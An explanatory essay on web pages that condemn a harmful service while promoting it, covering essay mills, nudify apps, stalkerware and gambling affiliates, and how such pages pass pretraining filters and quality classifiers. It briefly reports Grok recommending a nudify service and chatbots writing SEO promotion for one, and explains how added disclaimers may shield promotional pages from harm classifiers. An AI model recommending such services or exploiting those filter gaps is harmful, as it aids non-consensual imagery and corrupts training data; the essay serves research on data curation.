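# How pretraining on content that condemns a harm while promoting it shapes model norms

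## Web pages that condemn a harmful service and promote it

A condemn-and-promote page is a web page whose author criticizes a service but also directs readers to it. The service may be illegal, dangerous or just dishonest, and the publisher may earn a commission on customers who follow the links. Large language models learn from web text that can include these pages, and a model might pick up the disapproval, the promotion or both.

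The following example is an invention, and so are the five services in it.

> Best essay-writing services for students: our top five
>
> Handing in an essay that someone else wrote is cheating. It is unfair to your classmates, and it could cost you your degree.
>
> We compared five popular services on price, speed and quality.
>
> 1. Quillmoor, 9.6 out of 10. Best overall. Never missed a deadline in our tests.
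> 2. Inkwether, 9.2. Best for tight budgets.
> 3. Draftlow, 8.9. Best for science subjects.
> 4. Pagethorn, 8.5. Friendly support, day and night.
> 5. Nibcombe, 8.1. A solid choice for short essays.
>
> We may earn a commission when you order through our links.
>
> Button: VISIT SITE

A stated norm is a claim in a text about what is right or wrong. Here, it appears in the two sentences about cheating and its possible consequences. Shown conduct is what the author does in the text, whatever the author claims to believe. On this page, the author scores the sellers, matches them to different customers, chooses criteria that matter only to a buyer (price, speed, quality), and includes the button. The revealed incentive is the motive a reader can infer from that conduct, which here is the wish to earn commissions. The line about commissions is the best evidence of this motive. Without that line,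 the evidence would be weaker, but some would remain, since few people rank shops and build buttons linking to them without expecting something in return.

The page endorses a norm against cheating while helping readers break it. These conflict, but the page's claims are logically consistent, because cheating can be wrong even if Quillmoor is the best place to buy an essay.

Real essay sellers publish something close to this. In *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) examined five sellers from the first page of Google's results and chatted with their staff while posing as a student called Ryan. One seller warned on its website that students who hand in a bought essay are cheating and risk removal from their degree, but promised on its landing page that customers would get the grade they had ordered or their money back. An employee of another seller told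 Ryan in a single message that passing the work off as his own would be unethical and that plagiarism-detection software would never flag it. That assurance is mainly useful to someone who plans to hand the essay in. Wherever the sellers gave ethical guidance on their sites, they put it behind a tab or a link, in two cases in small print at the bottom of the landing page. These firms sold their own essays, whereas the publisher of the invented page earns from other people's sales, but they combine condemnation and promotion in much the same way.

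### Warnings, news reports and advertisements

Someone who sincerely warns against a service states the norm and gives no help in breaking it. *Are Essay Mills committing fraud?* (Draper, Ibezim and Newton, 2017) studied 31 essay sites and left out the companies' names, partly to avoid advertising them further. A publisher who calls a service harmful and then lists a top five does the opposite. But naming a company is weak evidence of promotion. The 2019 follow-up, *Are essay mills committing fraud?* (Draper and Reid-Hutchings), named three sellers when describing official rulings against their advertising, and it clearly wasn't recommending them.

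A news report names a service because the service is part of the story. The report may not state any norm, and it has no scores or order button. Such pages are hard to classify automatically. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built a classifier to separate web pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it, and most of its false alarms were pages that only reported a harmful incident. Sellers also use news coverage as advertising. One seller in the sample of Medway and colleagues boasted that a newspaper had bought an essay undercover and that a lecturer had judged it good.

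An open advertisement promotes the service without condemning it. Another seller assured customers on its website that buying a paper was not cheating, and when Ryan asked its employee if he could just hand the essay in, the employee said yes. A model will not learn from a page like that that buying essays is wrong.

A harm-reduction guide is harder to classify. Harm reduction means limiting the damage from conduct that some people will engage in whatever they are told, as needle exchanges do for drug use. For example, a students' union might write a guide for students who already deal with essay sellers. The guide calls cheating wrong, but it also names two sellers that have blackmailed customers and one that deletes customers' records on request. It meets the definition of a condemn-and-promote page because it states a norm and steers readers away from some sellers and towards another.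 It differs from other such pages in that the union chose which sellers to name on safety grounds and earns nothing from orders.

A careful person can find out who published the guide and where its links lead. But if the invented page had no commission line and used safer-sounding criteria, the two texts would begin to look alike. A filter might not be able to tell them apart, and a model might learn the same things from both.

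### How the money works

In affiliate marketing, a seller pays a publisher for each visitor or customer the publisher sends. Fortune (2024) explained that a website might earn a commission when somebody clicks a link on one of its pages and buys the product, so a site full of such links can become lucrative once it reaches the top of Google's results. Sites try to get there through search engine optimisation (SEO), which means writing and placing pages so that they rank high. Fortune put the SEO business at $76 billion for 2023.

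None of this is disreputable in itself. Google's spam policies for web search list original reviews, rigorous testing and product comparisons among the marks of a good affiliate page. Google objects to "thin" affiliate pages, whose publishers copy the merchant's descriptions and add nothing. But Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, thought it reasonable to suspect that affiliate marketing rewards the mass production of low-quality pages tuned for search engines, though they noted that the evidence had so far been anecdotal.

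Disclosure rules can lead publishers to state their financial incentive on the page. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, advises people who are paid for endorsements to say so in simple words that readers will not miss. It does not consider a general notice on the home page sufficient, nor a button marked "disclosure" that leads to another page. If a publisher follows this advice, a model trained on the page can learn from the stated motive along with the rest of the text, rather than having only the publisher's conduct to infer it from.

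### Why a publisher might add disapproval

Warning readers against a product while living on the commission from it seems odd. Legal cover is the explanation with the most evidence, but that evidence concerns sellers, whose legal position differs from an affiliate's. All 31 sites that Draper and colleagues examined in 2016 described their essays as for research only, yet also guaranteed that the work was free of plagiarism, which the researchers counted as an obvious contradiction. The research-only terms could help a seller accused of fraud. To convict someone of fraud in England at the time, a court had to find that ordinary people would call the conduct dishonest and that the defendant knew this. A seller whose terms forbade students to submit the essay would probably have escaped conviction on the second point, which is why Draper and Reid-Hutchings describe the sellers as protecting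 themselves.

In 2017 the UK Supreme Court dropped the requirement that defendants know their conduct is dishonest. Draper and Reid-Hutchings thought it reasonable to expect that sellers would change how they operated, but the 2019 counts in *Are essay mills committing fraud?* show little sign of this. Of what appear to be 25 sites, 24 still carried the research-only statement and 21 still guaranteed plagiarism-free work. The researchers also compared the sites' advertising with their terms and judged it potentially misleading on 68% of sites, up from 31% in the earlier sample. The disclaimers had been most useful under the old legal test. Perhaps sellers kept them in the hope of some protection, or perhaps they had stopped thinking about text that everyone in the trade copies. The researchers read the websites but did not ask the owners their reasons.

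Regulators can also prompt sellers to publish disapproving text. Between March 2018 and January 2019, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority upheld complaints against three essay sellers because customers would expect to be able to submit the essays without risk. Newton and Draper (2018) responded to the first ruling with a parody in *Essay mill disclaimers are a joke*. It presents a sample essay with a disclaimer at the top, which the imaginary seller says is there because of the ruling. The parody doesn't prove why real sellers add disclaimers, but it is plausible that a seller under pressure would add a warning and leave the sales pitch in place.

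The evidence that platform rules motivate the condemnation is weaker. Google may demote or remove pages that break its policies, so an affiliate has reason to make a page look like original editorial work, and adding a paragraph on ethics takes little effort. However, Google's examples of added value do not include moral disapproval, so any publishers who add it for this reason are guessing at what the company wants.

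Search ranking could be a more direct motive. People nervous about a service search for whether it is legal or safe, and a page that discusses the law and the dangers can turn up in those searches. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane found probable affiliates of a different harmful service ordering machine-written articles on "teen safety" or legality that still linked to the service. This fits the motive well, but the evidence covers one small group of promoters.

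Condemning a service may also reassure customers. A publisher who admits that a product is risky may look more honest, and readers may then trust its ranking more. Medway and colleagues identified ten kinds of reassurance on the sellers' landing pages, from expert writers and guarantees to confidentiality and sympathy for overworked students. Ethical warnings are not one of the ten, so this explanation is a conjecture. The closest example in their material is a seller who told students to "beware of quacks" and then presented itself as the safe choice. Some publishers may also mean what they write about cheating, since people do sell things they disapprove of.

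### How a page becomes training data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model reads a huge corpus and learns to predict the next piece of text. Ordinarily, nobody labels the sentence about cheating as a lesson or the ranking as a bad example, and the model learns to predict both.

Much of the corpus comes from the web. Mendu and colleagues name three common sources: Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned-up collections that draw on it. These are too large for people to check by hand, so developers use harm filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove text judged harmful. The crudest is a blocklist, which removes every page containing certain words and so can remove a medical article on suicide prevention along with harmful pages. Mendu and colleagues instead sorted pages into Safe, Topical (discussing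 a harm) and Toxic (promoting one). A page that condemns a harmful service while promoting it fits both Topical and Toxic.

A quality classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble text that developers have chosen as good training material, such as encyclopedia articles or textbooks. The score need not reflect harm, so a tidy, well-spelled comparison of essay services might score rather well. When preparing the text, developers also commonly keep a page's visible words and drop its link addresses, including the code that would credit the affiliate. The remaining text reveals the publisher's incentive only where the publisher put it into words.

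Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant with the behaviour its developer has chosen, for instance by training it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This stage can hide, weaken or reverse habits from pretraining. A chatbot that refuses to recommend an essay service may have learned the refusal from web pages or from post-training, and one cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

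### Judgement and conduct in a model

"Model norm" can mean a model's tendency to judge conduct as right or wrong, or its tendency to assist with that conduct or refuse. A model asked whether it is acceptable to buy an essay and hand it in may well answer that this is cheating. The same model may recommend a reliable service to a user who asks for one and says the deadline is tonight. A researcher who asks only the moral question will not learn whether the model would help. A model can also refuse to help with something it does not describe as wrong.

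A model that imitated the invented page faithfully would condemn cheating and recommend Quillmoor in the same answer. That answer would not be enough to show that the model had trained on such a page, because it could have learned the disapproval from university websites and the recommendation from plain advertisements.

The evidence has to establish whether pages that both condemn and promote a service change a model's judgement or its conduct, and whether their effect differs from that of the same condemnation and promotion on separate pages. Most of the relevant studies had other purposes. Medway and colleagues studied how sellers win over students, and Mendu and colleagues wanted cleaner training data. Neither team trained a chatbot on pages like the Quillmoor one and then asked it for an essay service.

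## Case reports on how these pages are made and where they are placed

The best-documented promoters of this kind work in the fake nude image trade. A customer of what researchers call a nudify service uploads an ordinary photograph of a real person, usually a woman, and gets back an AI-generated nude image of that person, who has not consented and may never find out.

In a study for Graphika, a company that investigates online campaigns, Patane tracked these services' advertising from August 2025 to March 2026. Patane used targeted search queries, websites' source code and domain records, and platforms' ad lookup tools, but did not test the services. These methods are good for finding what promoters publish, but identifying the promoters still takes some guesswork. Patane thinks affiliates were "likely" behind the articles and PDFs described below, which on Graphika's scale means a probability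 of 55 to 80%.

Nudify services offer partners a share of the revenue from customers they refer. One service says its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, which Patane could not verify. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, reports that a service, presumably the same one, claims to have paid out that much in commissions at up to 40% of revenue. Both reports are therefore probably repeating a single claim by a company that wants to recruit more affiliates. The institute's researchers found dedicated affiliate pages on at least 12 of 181 nudify sites, and several other sites mentioned such schemes in their small print.

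Promoters do seem to be motivated by rewards. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities around these services, tracked how often promoters on Reddit mentioned the leading apps. Mentions of the most popular app dropped suddenly in October 2025, when its owner changed the terms of service so that it could end reward schemes and take back credits. Most later mentions came from users complaining about lost credits. The timing could be a coincidence, though the complaints make that less likely.

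### Articles written by a chatbot

Between 18 February and 18 March 2026, Patane found 54 publicly viewable chats on a general-purpose AI platform. In each, someone had used much the same prompt to request a promotional article that was "SEO friendly" and "ready to rank on Google", with buttons linking to the promoted service. Timestamps in the source code date the chats to between 23 October 2025 and 18 March 2026. The promoters made several in batches, some within about ten minutes.

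Of the 54 chats, 22 promoted a single nudify service, the same one that Grok, the chatbot on X, was recommending to some users who asked. The others promoted AI companions and adult entertainment sites, which may produce sexual images but do not necessarily use photographs of real people. In 44 of the chats, the article linked to the same profile page, which advertised four companion or adult sites, so at least 12 chats must have both promoted the nudify service and linked to that profile. This suggests that few people were involved, and a single affiliate could have made the whole collection.

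The prompts for the nudify service included those mentioned earlier for articles on "teen safety" and legality, and the resulting articles linked directly to the service. This is the closest documented case of someone deliberately making a condemn-and-promote page, since the promoter chose a cautionary subject and put a sales link in the article.

This case still does not quite show the full pattern. Patane does not report how many prompts were of this kind or whether the finished articles expressed any disapproval. It is hard to write about teen safety without admitting some danger, but an article on legality could easily conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Patane also could not tell whether the promoter meant the chats to be public or they had leaked through the platform's sharing function, though search engines had indexed them either way.

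Any warnings in these articles may have come from the chatbot that wrote them, not from the promoter. Developers train chatbots to be careful about harmful subjects, so a request for an article on legality might well produce an unrequested paragraph on consent. The promoter would have had little reason to delete it, since it made the article look more respectable. This is conjecture, but if it is right, some condemn-and-promote pages contain warnings that result from a chatbot's training, alongside promotion by someone seeking commission, and a later model could train on those pages.

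These articles are a tiny part of the service's promotion. Between April 2025 and February 2026, about 45,000 accounts on X posted more than 74,000 advertisements for it. Patane judged these accounts very likely to be automated or fake. The posts followed 16 templates, in which the writer marvelled at the tool and urged others to try it. Training data that included everything written to promote this service would contain far more plain advertising than articles on teen safety.

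### PDFs on other people's websites

Affiliates also need somewhere to publish their text, and search engines give new websites little weight. Between August and October 2025, Patane found that Google was returning PDFs promoting nudify services and companion sites from dozens of university and government websites. Harvard Business School, the University of Wollongong in Australia and state agencies in California and New York were among the unwilling hosts. The promoters very likely chose these sites because search engines treat such domains as trustworthy.

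The PDFs followed nearly identical formats. They repeated the trade's key terms and had "try" buttons that took readers to the services. As Patane describes them, the PDFs express no disapproval, so by the definitions used here they are ordinary advertisements in a respectable setting. In a story carried by the Johnson County Post, Kansas News Service reporters described opening PDFs on the Kansas attorney general's domain that gave instructions for reaching illicit websites. Another document there promised free money through a payment app. By the next day the links no longer worked, but Google still listed them.

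Spammers had been doing this for years with other bait. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) examined 176,208 "clickbait" PDFs, which use a message or picture on the first page to lure the reader into clicking. It found that 89% had spread through manipulated search results. The follow-up, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), collected 4.6 million of them from 177,835 hosts over 17 months. Some uploaders had broken into the hosts, but others used free storage or free subdomains that anyone could sign up for.

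These totals cover every kind of bait, so they do not measure the trade in fake nudes, but they show that the channel Patane's affiliates used is large and cheap. A language model can learn almost nothing from a clickbait PDF with one picture and a fake button, but the keyword-heavy PDFs that Patane describes contain a good deal of text.

Essay sellers have also altered existing pages. According to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘infiltrating university websites’*, researchers searched American university domains for links to 14 prominent sellers and found 117 compromised sites. A later search of Australian educational domains found 179 instances. Sellers had inserted ghostwritten passages with links into student-service pages and redirected links for legitimate services to essay sellers.

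A page altered in this way has two authors. The university might tell students to do their own work, and a few lines later the seller might recommend somewhere to buy it. The university's condemnation would be sincere, but a model would be trained on both passages as a single document. This is only a possibility, because Times Higher Education does not report how many of the altered pages contained advice on academic honesty.

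### How customers reach the services

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that the 181 nudify sites on its list drew an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. It also broke down 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites over the three months to February by source. People typed the address or used a bookmark for 52.5% of these visits. Another 25% came from unpaid search results, 16.1% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. All of these figures are estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic, and the institute treats them as indications of scale.

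When someone searches, opens a list of the "best" tools and follows a link from it to a service, the visit counts as a referral. It counts as organic search only if they click straight from the results page to the service. The visits that such lists send directly are therefore an unknown share of the 26 million referral visits, which also include links from every other sort of website. Search and referrals together make up two-fifths of the traffic, but that whole share can't be credited to promotional articles.

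Promotional pages could also lead to visits that these categories don't credit to them. A reader may remember a service's name from an article and type it in a week later, which counts as a direct visit. Links from other sites can also raise a service's position in search results. The owners of the ten sites have good reason to care about that position, because paid search brought them only about 1,400 visits in three months.

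The articles are easy to find. When the institute's researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for nudify tools, all three returned links to the tools on the first page, and articles promoting specific tools were among the top results. Some of these articles had appeared in niche outlets covering technology or pornography, one in a publication about affiliate marketing, and others on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Yahoo and Microsoft in 2025 to steer users away from this material and provide warnings. A warning above the search results might help a person, but it would not affect a model trained on the article, because the warning is not part of the page.

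Some of the articles did carry a warning. The institute describes lists of the best undressing apps that began with tools for undressing women and only later explained that ethical use requires one's own pictures or the subject's explicit permission. It calls the messages "mixed and contradictory". The text of these lists is closer to the invented Quillmoor page than anything in Patane's report is. But the norm is weaker, because the writers disapprove only of using the tool without consent and leave readers free to approve of the tool itself. The consent condition also conflicts with how the services are promoted, since promoters talk about undressing "any woman" or an ex-girlfriend.

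The institute does not say how many lists were like this. The closest thing to a count is the analysis of promoters in *It Takes a Forum*, which found the word "consent" in one of 3,683 samples. This is a crude test, since a promoter can warn readers about the law without using the word, and a forum post has less room for ethics than a long article. But a result so close to zero suggests that most promoters do not include legal or ethical warnings. The mixed message may come mainly from people who write long articles for search engines.

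### Disclaimers and sales pitches in other trades

Consumer spyware lets one person secretly read another's messages and follow their movements, and its sellers' marketing was contradictory. Citizen Lab's *The Predator in Your Pocket* (2019) examined the marketing of nine companies in late 2018 and again in May 2019. Six explicitly sold their software for spying on partners.

One of the six companies put two versions of its message on the same page. The visible text advertised the software to parents worried about bullies and predators. In the source code, Citizen Lab found hidden text suggesting the software to people who wanted to spy on a husband or wife, and recommending it for being inconspicuous. Search engines could read both versions. Some programs that extract page text for training might discard the hidden text, but others might keep it, and a language model would then train on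 a sales pitch that ordinary visitors did not see.

On its blog, the same company urged readers to use monitoring for safety instead of looking for cunning ways to read a partner's texts. Citizen Lab treats the passage as promotion, which is fair given the company's other pages, though on its own it reads more like a reproach. The passage was also full of phrases that a suspicious partner might search for online. A second company posted on Facebook that snooping on a spouse's messages might end badly, while its website recommended checking a spouse's Snapchat. Citizen Lab did not count such contradictions, so these examples don't show how common they were.

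Draper and colleagues examined 31 essay-selling sites in July 2016. All of them stated that their essays were for research only, yet 20 let customers specify the grade. Someone who wants an essay purely for research doesn't need a particular grade, so on about two-thirds of the sites, this option made little sense for customers who obeyed the disclaimer, even leaving aside the plagiarism-free guarantees. Sixteen sites disclaimed liability for how customers used the work.

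These rates are high, but they are per website, and developers usually assemble a training corpus from individual pages. If a disclaimer is in the terms and conditions and the choice of grade is on the order form, they may enter the corpus as two unrelated documents. A research-only clause is also a weak condemnation, since a seller can include one without calling cheating wrong.

The evidence on gambling comes from journalists, and disclaimers look rarer there. In *Social media influencers steer millions of Europeans to unlicensed gambling websites*, Peigné, Maggiore and colleagues (2026) identified streamers from seven European countries who sent viewers to casinos without a European licence. One former affiliate showed them an agreement that paid €100 for each player who signed up, plus 40% of the player's losses, so the promoter earned more when players lost more. The reporters had no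 evidence that all the streamers they named knew the casinos were unlicensed, or that they had profited from players' losses.

Only a few of the accounts had a detailed disclaimer. An Italian streamer's notice said that gambling can cause addiction and is forbidden to minors, and that viewers were responsible for checking that a site was legal where they lived. The streamer routinely promoted unlicensed casinos on the same channels. A Portuguese influencer told viewers in a video that if they destroyed their lives by spending money, it was entirely their own responsibility, and that for the influencer it was "a market opportunity". The influencer acknowledges the harm and the incentive but shows little or no disapproval of the casinos, and a model trained on a transcript might mostly learn that the customer is to blame.

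### From search results to a training corpus

None of these investigators measured how much of this text enters a training corpus, and their methods do not allow an estimate. Patane and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue both began by searching for the trade's own vocabulary, so their finding it does not show how common it is. Journalists choose to cover the attorney general's website over a neglected parish council's, and such striking cases can make the pages look more common than they are. Closed groups and undiscovered sites bias the count downward, and the institute warns that its list almost certainly misses many sites.

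Prominence in search results is also a poor guide to how common these pages are in training data. Bevendorff and colleagues followed 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results used affiliate marketing, but only a small portion of product reviews on the web as a whole did. Their queries concerned ordinary products, and the proportions for harmful services could be different. Still, a broad sample of the web, such as Common Crawl, should contain a smaller share of affiliate pages than Google's results do. Spammers who upload thousands of near-copies would raise that share, at least until the developer removed duplicates.

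Someone could count these pages directly. The researchers in the Times Higher Education story started from 14 known sellers and looked for links to them. The same method would work on a raw web archive, which still contains the link addresses that developers later strip out. Someone would then read a sample of the linking pages and record how many of the writers also disapprove of the seller. The result would be an estimate of how many pages both condemn and promote a seller before filtering, which could then be used to judge how many the filters remove.

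## Tests of whether data filters and quality classifiers catch these pages

Researchers have tested data filters on hate speech, pornography, false claims and junk text, but apparently never on a set of pages that condemn a service and also promote it. These tests still show what each kind of filter responds to, so we can make a fair guess about what would happen to the Quillmoor page.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence for cleaning web data, which developers call curation. One program extracts the main text of each page and another identifies its language. Simple rules then remove pages that look like junk, and a last step removes near-duplicates. Some developers add a list of banned web addresses, a harm filter or a trained quality classifier, and the order of the steps varies.

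### Addresses and extracted text

An address blocklist removes every page on a listed site, whatever the page says, but it works only if somebody has noticed the site. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted the domain names in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl for *Organize the Web* (a token is a word or part of one). About 18,500 domains had more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. A well-known essay seller may well be on a blocklist, but a small blog that ranks essay sellers probably isn't. Blocklists are also little use against the PDFs that affiliates planted on university and government sites, since no developer wants to lose every page on Harvard's site.

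An extractor then turns the page's code into plain text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used one called Resiliparse, which the makers of two large open datasets also used. It discards menus, boilerplate and other material outside the main content. Link addresses normally disappear at this step, though the phrase "our links" on the Quillmoor page would survive. It is harder to predict whether the button's text would survive. Many web designers build a button as an ordinary link with a coloured background, in which case the training text might include "VISIT SITE" without the address. If the button is a picture, it may leave no text.

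Text extractors could also remove the commission line. Publishers often put this notice in a footer or sidebar that appears on every page, and extractors tend to discard such material. The notice is more likely to reach a model if the publisher follows the FTC's advice and puts it where readers will not miss it. Nobody seems to have measured how often extractors keep these notices.

Measurements exist for one kind of advertising, the ads that ad networks insert automatically when a page loads. In Common Crawl, Graf and colleagues found more than a million slots for these ads on 330,567 pages. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text ad. The team then reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser so that the slots could fill. About three-quarters of the slots filled with separate frames whose contents the extractor could not read, and the few with readable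 text contained no advertiser's words.

Graf and colleagues left out affiliate links and sponsored articles because the site's owner controls them. An affiliate article is the main content of its page, so the extractor is designed to keep it. Extraction therefore removes the advertising that is easiest to recognise and keeps advertising written as an article. It probably also makes such an article harder to recognise as advertising, since it removes the tracked links and perhaps the commission notice.

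The next filters are simple rules about the shape of the text. Graf and colleagues applied rules on features such as document length, word length, the proportion of symbols and the amount of repetition. The invented Quillmoor page might fail for being too short, but a real list with a few hundred words on each seller would not. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of C4 established rules that work on single lines, and such a rule can discard a line that is not a sentence. On the Quillmoor page, it might cut the title and the button but leave both the warning about cheating and the praise for Quillmoor's punctuality.

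### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Word lists and toxicity classifiers are the traditional harm filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, then tested seven of the filters on English pages from Common Crawl. They wanted to know which groups of people the filters remove from the data, so they looked only at text that names a person. Their percentages are therefore only a rough guide to the web at large.

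They tried two word lists. The most frequent matches were mostly sexual words for the first list and mostly words connected with race and misogyny for the second. The Quillmoor page would pass both, because it uses the same vocabulary as any shopping guide. The first list would probably flag both an article promoting a nudify service and a charity's warning about the same service.

The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the text, and they disagreed about which text to remove. Perspective, a widely used scoring tool, flagged 459 sentences; a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155; and a classifier previously used to clean an open dataset flagged 2,649. Only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by the third classifier were also flagged by profanity-check. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it removed toxic text unless the developer names the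 tool.

None of the three is a good fit for affiliate pages anyway. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion, and affiliate pages are polite. A toxicity classifier would be more likely to flag a furious student's post calling essay sellers parasites than a publisher's page ranking those sellers.

### A classifier for promotion

The Safe, Topical and Toxic classes used by Mendu and colleagues are more relevant here because they depend on intent. For illegal activities, Topical includes policy discussions and cybersecurity awareness material, while Toxic includes guides to fraud and promotion of darknet markets (hidden online markets often used for illegal goods). By that definition, a page that ranks illegal sellers is Toxic even if its first paragraph condemns them.

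To build a test set, the researchers took a million random pages from Common Crawl and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pick out about 50,000 that might involve some harm. They assembled a set of 491 pages from these and some unrelated pages. Two specialists labelled each page separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was respectable, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but even specialists sometimes disagreed about whether a page promotes a harm.

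The classifier was a long prompt for GPT-4o, with instructions and worked examples on the difference between discussing a harm and promoting it. Judged by the specialists' labels, 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic (its precision), and it found 79% of the toxic pages (its recall). On the same set, Perspective had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 51%. With Gemini 2 Flash, the same prompt found 55% of the toxic pages, and with a smaller reasoning model it found 3%. The researchers had tuned the prompt to GPT-4o, and today's models might do better, but a developer who reused the prompt would need to test it again.

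Precision and recall were lower for illegal activities, at 77% each. These figures are based on only 21 toxic pages, of which the classifier found about 16, and it wrongly flagged about five other pages. With so few pages, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%. Recall was lower still for hate and violence (61%) and ideological harm (57%). Mendu and colleagues attribute the hate and violence result to pages that only report an incident, which also caused most of the false alarms in their cheaper classifier.

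That classifier, HarmFormer, is a small model that the team trained on about 253,000 pages labelled by the prompt. It scored 0.88 for precision and 0.81 for recall against the prompt's labels, not human ones, so copying the prompt's mistakes counts as correct. HarmFormer takes in at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words. Some of the lists that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue described began with tools for undressing women and mentioned consent only later. If such a list is long, HarmFormer might classify the page without processing the part about consent.

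Mendu and colleagues then ran the prompt on a million pages from each of three sources. The table gives the estimated share of pages in each class.

| Source | Toxic, all harms | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, all harms | Topical, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

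The share of pages promoting illegal activities is about the same in the cleaned collections C4 and FineWeb as in the raw archive, but the share of pages that discuss harms is much higher in the cleaned collections. Mendu and colleagues attribute this increase to the quality filters, which remove shopping sites and so leave a larger proportion of news, health and legal pages. The prompt's errors affect all of these estimates, and the differences in the share of pages promoting illegal activities are too small to support strong conclusions.

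Condemn-and-promote pages must be either in that table or among the Safe pages it omits. Essay selling is hard to place because the classification covers hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm, and its examples do not include academic cheating. Where selling essays is legal, the Quillmoor page could be classed as Safe regardless of its warning or ranking. A ranking of nudify services should be classed as Toxic, since that class covers content that normalises non-consensual sexual acts.

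When the classification covers a service, the definition is clear, but the classifier's output might not be. The researchers did not report separate results for pages that contain both disapproval and promotion. A good language model would probably detect five ranked sellers on a page, but a firm paragraph about the law might also affect its label, particularly if it had been instructed not to penalize serious discussion.

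### Why a disclaimer is the reverse problem

Researchers have studied a related confusion in more detail, between what philosophers call use and mention. Someone who says that a vaccine alters people's DNA uses the claim, while someone who quotes it to refute it only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could tell the difference, using pairs of texts in which one made a hateful or false statement and the other, written as counterspeech, objected to it.

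The best model they tried, GPT-4, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. On the more practical task of detecting hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of these replies, respectively. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had also confused use with mention, and 4.5% of the rest. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

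A harm filter that flags pages for discussing a harm removes too many sincere warnings. A university's page against essay mills has to mention them, so the filter might remove it from the training data. The natural remedy is to teach the classifier to treat disapproval as a sign that a page is harmless.

That remedy backfires on pages that condemn a harm while promoting it. In counterspeech, the author disapproves of someone else's harmful words, but on the Quillmoor page, the author both disapproves of the harm and recommends it. A classifier that lets pages through because they contain disapproval will let this one through too. The more developers do to protect sincere critics, the more they may also protect promoters who add a disclaimer.

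The experiment by Gligorić and colleagues does not show how large this effect is, because each of their texts was meant to be either an attack or an objection. GPT-4 mistook use for mention in only about 4% of cases, but those hateful and false statements were not presented as criticism. The error rate could be much higher for promotional pages with disclaimers.

Asking whether a page would help a reader obtain the service avoids some of the trouble, because the answer depends on what the author does rather than what the author says about the service. Mendu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between promoting and discussing. Some cases remain hard to classify, such as the students' union guide that names sellers on safety grounds.

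A direct test would take little work. Someone could add a paragraph of condemnation to each of a set of plainly promotional pages, then run the original and edited versions through the same classifier. If the classifier labeled the edited versions Topical more often, the difference would measure how much a disclaimer protects a promotional page from being caught. Running sincere warnings through as well would show how many of them the classifier wrongly flags in order to catch the promotional pages.

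### What quality classifiers reward

Quality classifiers remove far more text than harm filters do, so they probably have more effect on whether these pages stay in the training data. The simplest ones learn from a set of good documents and a set of bad ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier built one by following a method used for GPT-3, with 50,000 Wikipedia documents as the good examples and 50,000 random web pages as the bad ones. The classifier learns which features distinguish the two sets, and the developer discards pages that score below a threshold.

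Two later classifiers became standard tools for open datasets. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on ratings of web pages' educational value by a larger language model, Llama-3-70B. The DCLM classifier works on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its makers trained it to recognise text resembling a reference collection that, Wettig and colleagues report, consisted mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Because it favours text that resembles a chatbot's answers, it might rate the promotional articles that Patane found people ordering from a chatbot rather too highly, though nobody seems to have scored them.

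*Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the documents that the two classifiers rated highly in one Common Crawl snapshot and found that only 368 of their top 1,000 domains were the same. The researchers concluded that developers should combine several classifiers to find more good text. That is sensible, but it also means that a page may need a high score from only one of them to be kept.

Stranisci and Hardmeier checked how many of the sentences flagged as harmful by their word lists and toxicity classifiers would survive a quality filter. A filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and an even larger share of the flagged ones (93.5% according to the paper's text, 90.5% according to its table). A filter trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The researchers conclude that quality is no substitute for safety. Their results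 suggest a slightly worse problem, since both filters favoured the flagged sentences. Perhaps these sentences came disproportionately from news stories and other continuous prose, which tends to look like good writing.

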